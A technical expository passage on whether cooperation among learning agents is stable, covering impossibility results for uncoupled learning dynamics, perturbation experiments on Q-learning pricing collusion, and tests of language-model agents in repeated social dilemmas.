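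When every $a_i = 1$, all three agents randomise equally. If agent 1's probability moves slightly to $y$, the new joint policy is the equilibrium of another game in which only agent 3's payoffs are different. In that game a convergent rule must leave agent 1 at rest. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest in the original game. This holds for every $y$ near one half, so agent 1's rate of change doesn't respond to its own probability. The same is true of the other two agents. All the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are therefore zero, so its eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts, just as at the mixed equilibria of the replicator equation.

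In games with one equilibrium $x^*$, the trivial rule $\dot x = x^* - x$ always converges to it, but the agents need everybody's payoffs to calculate $x^*$. In some families of games, an agent can infer enough about the others' payoffs from its own. In a two-agent zero-sum game, for example, an agent's payoffs completely determine the other agent's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can converge in such families, including two-agent potential games and games that agents can solve by eliminating dominated actions.

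Convergence proofs for particular families keep appearing. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study agents that affect a common state, such as a market price, and may not know they have competitors. Each agent attributes the others' effects to the state's own behaviour and to noise. The agents still converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability one if that equilibrium satisfies a stability condition, because each agent's estimated model captures the average effect of the others' strategies. When the equilibrium wasn't globally stable, some simulations kept oscillating. In the main application, the agents are firms that choose quantities, so the theorem gives conditions under which independent learners end up competing instead of colluding.

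Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium with probability one, if one exists. The agents search until they find it and then stop, which is quite different from steadily lowering a $V$.

### One rule for two games

The 2003 proof assumes that an agent's policy is its entire state. A higher-order rule gives each agent extra variables, such as a forecast of its payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for almost any isolated equilibrium at which every agent uses all its actions, some uncoupled higher-order rule makes that equilibrium locally exponentially stable. The same rule works for games with slightly different payoffs, but its designer has to know roughly which game the agents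 will play.

Toonsi and Shamma use two four-agent games to show that no single rule can work for all such equilibria. Each agent has the same payoff matrix in both games, and the equilibrium is the same. In the cyclic game, each agent's payoff depends on the next agent, and agent 4's depends on agent 1. In the paired game, agents 1 and 4 play each other, as do agents 2 and 3.

The argument is easiest to follow with two actions and no extra variables. Let $w_i$ be agent $i$'s deviation from equilibrium, and let $k_i$ measure how strongly it responds to the agent that affects its payoff. The linearised systems are

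$$\text{cyclic:}\quad \dot w_1 = k_1w_2,\quad \dot w_2 = k_2w_3,\quad \dot w_3 = k_3w_4,\quad \dot w_4 = k_4w_1,$$

$$\text{paired:}\quad \dot w_1 = k_1w_4,\quad \dot w_2 = k_2w_3,\quad \dot w_3 = k_3w_2,\quad \dot w_4 = k_4w_1 .$$

The determinants of these matrices are $-k_1k_2k_3k_4$ and $+k_1k_2k_3k_4$. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, its sign depends only on how many eigenvalues there are. Both matrices have the same number of eigenvalues but determinants of opposite sign, so the two systems can't both be stable. Extra variables add rows and columns to the matrices, but switching games still swaps the columns for agents 2 and 4, which reverses the sign of the determinant whenever the number of actions is even.

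Toonsi and Shamma prove that stabilising even a single mixed equilibrium sometimes requires extra variables that are unstable by themselves. An agent with such variables may fail to find its best action even when its payoffs never change, which would be strange for a learning algorithm.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, no deterministic, continuous rule for changing the joint policy converges to the Nash equilibria in a suitably strong sense, even if the agents know all the payoffs and can coordinate their updates however they like. Its example is a game for two agents with three actions each. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the bold cells are Nash equilibria.

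| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| Row 3 | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

From row 1, column 1, the column agent can switch to column 3 and still get 1. From there the row agent can switch to row 2 and still get −1. Continuing this way takes us through all six equilibria and back to the first, and no switch changes the payoff of the agent who makes it. The mixtures between consecutive equilibria are also equilibria, so the Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Game theorists call a game with such coincidental ties degenerate.

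The space of joint policies has no holes, but a loop has one. If a continuous rule led every starting point to the loop and kept nearby paths close to it, the whole space would have the same kind of hole. Since it doesn't, paths from some starting points must stay away from the loop. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the shape of a set that attracts or repels nearby paths.

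The words "suitably strong" matter because a rule can send every start in this game to an equilibrium. Such a rule moves the agents straight toward one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop wherever they have nothing to gain. But arbitrarily small pushes can carry them along the loop, where the rule doesn't move them, and from the far side one more push sends them back across the space to the equilibrium where they started. Under the theorem's definition, this is a failure to converge. The point on a circle with speed $1 - \cos\theta$ fails for the same reason, since a tiny push sends it all the way round.

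This condition can be restated in terms of Lyapunov functions. Charles Conley proved that every continuous system on a closed and bounded space has a function that falls along every path except at recurrent states, which are those the system can return to with the help of arbitrarily small pushes. So a Lyapunov function in this sense always exists, but it may be of no use. In Matching Pennies under the replicator equation, small pushes can take the agents from any closed loop to any other, so the function is constant. For the game above, Milionis and colleagues show that under every rule, some recurrent states aren't Nash equilibria or some Nash equilibria aren't recurrent.

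With payoffs between 0 and 1, the impossibility holds even if we accept approximate equilibria, where an agent could gain up to about 0.09 by changing its own policy. For a smaller fixed tolerance, it also holds for every game close enough to this one, so it doesn't depend on exact ties.

### What it costs to compute a rule and its function

Non-degenerate games, by contrast, have finitely many exact Nash equilibria, so a learning rule can move straight towards a chosen one, with the distance to it as $V$. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes this rule and a more complicated one under which several equilibria can be attracting. However, using these rules requires finding the equilibria first.

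They ask whether each step of a convergent rule could at least be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the work for one step grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. The number of steps may still be enormous. For the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium, the answer is almost certainly no, because computing a step in polynomial time would make it possible to find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time too. A single step gives a direction, the equilibrium lies somewhere along that line, and Biggar and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds any equilibrium on a given line.

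Their most general theorem concerns Lyapunov functions, and it involves three classes of search problem in which a solution always exists:

- **PPAD** contains the problems that we can translate into finding a Nash equilibrium. A typical one gives us the start of a path through a vast network, with an easy way to find the next and previous point, and asks for an end of some path.
- **PLS** contains problems of local search. We have an easy way to move from any candidate to a better one, with an easily computed score, and we have to find a candidate that the procedure can't improve.
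- **CLS** contains the problems that belong to both. Following a smooth function downhill until it levels off is typical.

Suppose a single easily computed rule led to a Nash equilibrium in every game after finitely many steps, and an easily computed function $V$ fell at every step. Finding a Nash equilibrium would then be a local search with $V$ as the score. Every problem in PPAD would also belong to PLS, so PPAD would equal CLS. Most researchers believe that PPAD and CLS are different. If they are right, no such pair of rule and function exists.

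Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without $V$, so that an easily computed convergent rule would be enough to make every problem in PPAD easy. They also show why this may be hard to prove. A natural proof would query the supposed rule at a manageable number of joint policies and work out an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can answer with tiny steps of an ordinary learning rule, which the questioner could have calculated without help, and then extend those answers to a rule that does converge.

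None of these results rules out a stability proof for a particular game and learning rule. The complexity theorem concerns methods that have to work for games of every size, and the results on uncoupled learning concern rules that have to work for more than one game. Milionis and colleagues rule out convergence from every starting point to the whole set of equilibria, even for a single game, but a cooperative equilibrium needs only its own basin of attraction. We can check whether the equilibrium is strict by comparing each agent's payoff with what it would get from each of its other actions, which takes forty comparisons for ten agents with five actions each. If it is strict, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is a local Lyapunov function for the replicator equation.

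## What happens when trained agents are perturbed on purpose?

An experimenter can push a group of trained agents off cooperation and watch what they do, even when nobody can write down a Lyapunov function for the group. Most of these experiments keep the agents' policies fixed during the test, so they measure whether the agents return to cooperation within play. There is much less evidence about whether agents return to cooperation through further learning.

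### Forcing a seller to undercut

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learners act as sellers, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering what both charged in the previous period. They explore less over time, and training normally ends once neither policy has changed for 100,000 periods. Across the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the sellers captured on average 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make.

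The experimenters then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, before letting both sellers follow their learned policies again. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the seller's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

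After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just returning mechanically to a stable equilibrium. The argument is weak, because even in a stable linear system a deviation can grow before it dies away.

With fixed policies and only $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible pairs of prices, every starting point can be checked. In 92% of sessions, all 225 led back to the long-run prices. Each of these sessions has a simple Lyapunov function, the number of periods left until the sellers reach their long-run prices (or price cycle). It is zero once they do and otherwise falls by one each period. In one session that Calvano and colleagues drew as a graph, this number averaged 6 and never exceeded 18.

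*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) draws similar graphs for sellers with four possible prices. There too, a price cut almost always follows a deviation, and the sellers then return to their long-run prices.

### Is the price war a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and no learning during the test. After a forced undercut, 98.2% of pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, in 4.7 periods on average.

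Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which gives its rival little reason to punish it. In 960 pairs of sellers, the rival still cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices recovered as they had after an undercut. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led to the same long-run outcome. Because these sellers would return to that outcome after any one-period shock to their prices, the researchers conclude that the return is not evidence of a learned punishment.

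If each seller's response to each of the 225 price pairs were picked at random, all price pairs would lead to the same outcome only about 8% of the time. The figure for trained pairs of sellers is 89%, so training clearly matters. But even the random sellers would return after about two-thirds of random shocks, so a high return rate is less impressive than it looks.

The two studies also differ on whether undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the forced one-period price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92% of their pairs. But when they calculated the best possible deviation, which can last many periods and exploit the rival's fixed responses, it raised profits by 17.5% on average. At least one seller had a profitable deviation in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, found that in about half of their sessions both sellers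 were already playing a best response to each other at the prices they actually reached. Differences in training may explain part of this difference, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their sellers for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts.

The frozen sellers return to high prices in either case, because they can't learn to do anything else. If they resumed learning and explored enough, one of them might discover the profitable deviation. Their earlier return to high prices after a perturbation would then do little to protect the cartel.

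Results for more modern algorithms are mixed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained neural-network sellers that can set any price within a range. They could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, while Q-learners needed roughly a million. The rival's response made 36% of the tested one-period deviations unprofitable. Where the response did not deter deviations from high prices, the profitable ones typically gained only hundredths of a percent, which gives a learning seller little reason to change.

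### Giving a seller a new partner

In another test, Calvano and colleagues left learning switched on and paired sellers from different sessions. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% of the cartel's extra profit, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether agents return to cooperation through learning. Replacing one seller moves the joint policy a long way at once, and only further learning can restore collusion. However, the sellers do not go back to their old joint policy. They have to find a way to collude with a partner whose responses are different.

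Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same swap with learning switched off. Collusion, measured on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each seller's policy therefore sustains high prices mainly with the partner it trained with, and most of the recovery in the earlier experiment must have come from renewed learning.

A test with smaller pushes would tell us more about stability. One could shift some of a trained pair's value estimates, let both sellers resume learning, and compare the pair with an undisturbed copy. Checking every starting point is impossible because the two sellers together have 6,750 value estimates, and each can take any value in a range.

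### Agents built on language models

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it plays a game, so its next action depends on the prompt, the conversation so far and some randomness. The conversation history is then the state of the system. If the agents go back to cooperating after a betrayal, they have returned within play. Return in learning would require further training.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) deliberately betrayed one of two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the profit on each unit. Each would produce 5 at the Nash equilibrium, but their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. They had reached 3.75 by round 5 without communicating.

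In round 6 the experimenters set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75, and the other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 they cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75. Producing 5.625 earns 31.6 if the other agent stays at 3.75 but only 24.6 if it produces 5, which is less than the 28.1 earned from mutual cooperation.

The experimenters made both the betrayal and the conciliatory move, so the test doesn't show that two agents left alone would have returned to cooperation. Yao and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the test. Their sample prompt for a companion game instructs agents to match a cooperative partner and to punish exploitation. If the agents in this test had similar instructions, they may only have been following them.

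### When a longer memory makes recovery harder

The amount of history an agent can see affects how long a single defection matters. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in four social dilemmas, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. They ran each setting three times, for up to 500 rounds. Cooperation deteriorated as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10.

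In one of the sharpest declines, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma 92% of the time when shown two past rounds, 85% with three, 36% with five and 21% with 80.

Liu and colleagues suggest that old defections remain in the prompt and make further defections more likely. A simple example shows how this could cause cooperation to collapse suddenly. Suppose each visible defection causes an average of 0.05 new defections per round. If it stays visible for two rounds, it causes 0.1 new defections, and the outbreak dies out. If it stays visible for 80 rounds, it causes 4, and defection spreads. The tipping point is 20 rounds. Agents with a shorter memory than that return to cooperation because they forget old defections, even if they never decide to forgive them.

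Liu and colleagues checked that the content of the history mattered, rather than its length, by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models tested then cooperated substantially more, and the effect weakened as more of the real history remained. The edit directly perturbed the state towards cooperation, but the invented records stayed in view, so we can't tell whether the agents would have kept cooperating without them.

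Writing out their reasoning often made the agents less cooperative. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason first.

### Exploitative partners and committed minorities

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against four partners with fixed strategies. Some partners were generous, while others were extortionate, meaning that they cooperated just enough to make it worth giving in to them. Each model played 50 episodes of 30 rounds against each partner.

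The three models trained to reason before answering usually retaliated. On average, they cooperated 49 percentage points less often after a partner had exploited them than after mutual cooperation. The two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated 7 points more often after being exploited, which keeps cooperation going after a mistake but gives an exploiter no reason to stop.

Jung and colleagues reminded models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. The reminder made one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, more selective, widening the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 percentage points. It didn't help the instruction-tuned model they tested.

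In another experiment, five copies of a model formed a group. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds without knowing whom they were playing. In some groups, two of the five were instructed to keep cooperating and not to retaliate, which made them a committed minority, meaning agents that behave the same way whatever the others do. Compared with agents in groups without a committed minority, its presence made the other three cooperate more if they were reasoning models and less if they were instruction-tuned models.

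The committed minority of agents stayed throughout, so the experiment measures how a group behaves under constant influence. Testing whether the new behaviour is stable by itself would require removing the minority's instructions and seeing whether cooperation lasts.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of persistent disturbance. They replaced 20% of the agents in networks of about 600 with players that chose at random in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as it had without the random players.

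### Small changes in wording

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed the prompt instead of the history. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt presented their strategic persona in a plain format, but only 23.0% of the time when it presented a matched persona in a descriptive format.

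The same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points when two copies played each other, but by an average of 27 points when it played against four fixed strategies. An agent that defects slightly more can provoke its partner, whose response then provokes further defection. Playing against a copy also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

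A prompt stays in place for the whole game, so rewording it changes the rule the agents follow, not just their current state. We have no reason to expect them to return to their earlier behaviour while the new wording remains. Even if a pair of agents reliably recovers from betrayals under one prompt, we can't assume it would do so under another with nearly the same meaning.

### Return times and recovery rates

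The simplest measure of stability is the return time, the number of rounds or updates until the agents are back within a chosen distance of cooperation and stay there for the rest of the test. It is best to try pushes of several sizes, because a sharp rise in return time as the pushes get larger can mean that the edge of the basin is near. Agents that start close to the edge barely move at first, so they take longer to return.

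To test for return in learning, the experimenter also has to check responses that cooperating agents seldom use. Two sellers might be charging their old prices again even though one of them would no longer retaliate against a defection. The experimenter could detect this change by giving each policy an invented history in which its partner has just defected.

Another measure is the share of random pushes from which the agents recover. It estimates how much of the tested region lies in the basin, and its precision depends on the number of trials, not the number of weights. With 1,000 independent trials, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

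How often trained agents return to cooperation depends heavily on how the experimenter samples the perturbations, so a recovery rate means little without that information. In the Stag Hunt under the replicator equation, two agents return to joint stag from about 22% of all joint policies. They always return if both agents' stag probabilities stay above 0.7 after the perturbation.

### Estimating Lyapunov exponents

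A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two copies of a system that start almost in the same state approach each other or move apart. If their states are $x(t)$ and $x'(t)$, it is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\ln\frac{\|x(t)-x'(t)\|}{\|x(0)-x'(0)\|},$$

where the initial distance is vanishingly small. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest usually dominates. If it is negative, small differences shrink exponentially. If it is positive, they grow exponentially, which in a bounded system is a sign of chaos.

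A Lyapunov function can prove that a system returns to an equilibrium from anywhere in a region, but a Lyapunov exponent describes only how tiny differences grow or shrink along one path. Under the replicator equation, the largest exponent is negative at both joint stag (−3) and joint hare (−7). A negative exponent can therefore show that the agents have settled, but not whether they are cooperating or how large a perturbation they would recover from.

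An exponent of zero is ambiguous. As with an eigenvalue whose real part is zero, the rest point may be stable or unstable.

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate Lyapunov exponents directly from training runs. They treat all the agents' parameters as the state of one noisy system and don't average out the noise. For each moment in a run, they find another moment when the parameters were nearly the same, then track how the distance between the parameters changes as training continues from each. They also measure how widely the parameters vary late in training and plot when the system returns close to an earlier state. Finally, they compute the correlation dimension, which is about 0 if the system settles at a point and about 1 if it follows a loop.

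Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied the method to agents with neural networks, using eight random seeds per game. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.039 in Matching Pennies and close to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, the game of Chicken and a three-agent coordination task. They take the near-zero values as signs of stability, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma as evidence of a stable fixed point. But by their own definition, near-zero values indicate cycles or neutral stability, while convergence to a noisy fixed point should give a negative exponent.

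The noise could explain the discrepancy. Suppose an agent's estimation error shrinks by 10% per round but also receives a new random shock each round. If two copies receive the same shocks, the distance between them shrinks by 10% per round, which gives an exponent of $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$. Two stretches of a single run receive different shocks, so the distance between them levels off instead of shrinking to zero. An exponent estimated from that distance can be close to zero even though the agent reliably corrects its errors. Running two copies from slightly different states with the same random numbers would avoid this problem.

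### What a finite number of trials can miss

Suppose agents recover in all of $n$ independent trials. If the true failure rate were $f$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
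| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits apply only to the kind of pushes the experimenter sampled. In a network with 10,000 weights, a random push of length 1 typically moves the weights by about 0.01 in any given direction. If one direction leads out of the basin, random pushes may never go far enough along it to reveal this. An adversary, or a consistent bias in the training data, could push the agents straight along it.

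A trial can also end too soon to reveal instability. Suppose the point that moves round a circle at speed $1-\cos\theta$ is pushed forward 0.001 radians from its rest point. After 1,000 units of time, it would still be only about 0.002 radians away, and an experimenter who stopped watching then might wrongly conclude that the rest point is stable. Likewise, collusion between sellers without memory can last longer than a simulation and still break down eventually.

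An experimenter who uses a fresh copy of the agents for each disturbance can miss the gradual loss of punishments that the agents seldom use. To detect this loss, the experimenter has to disturb the same agents repeatedly and let them learn in between.
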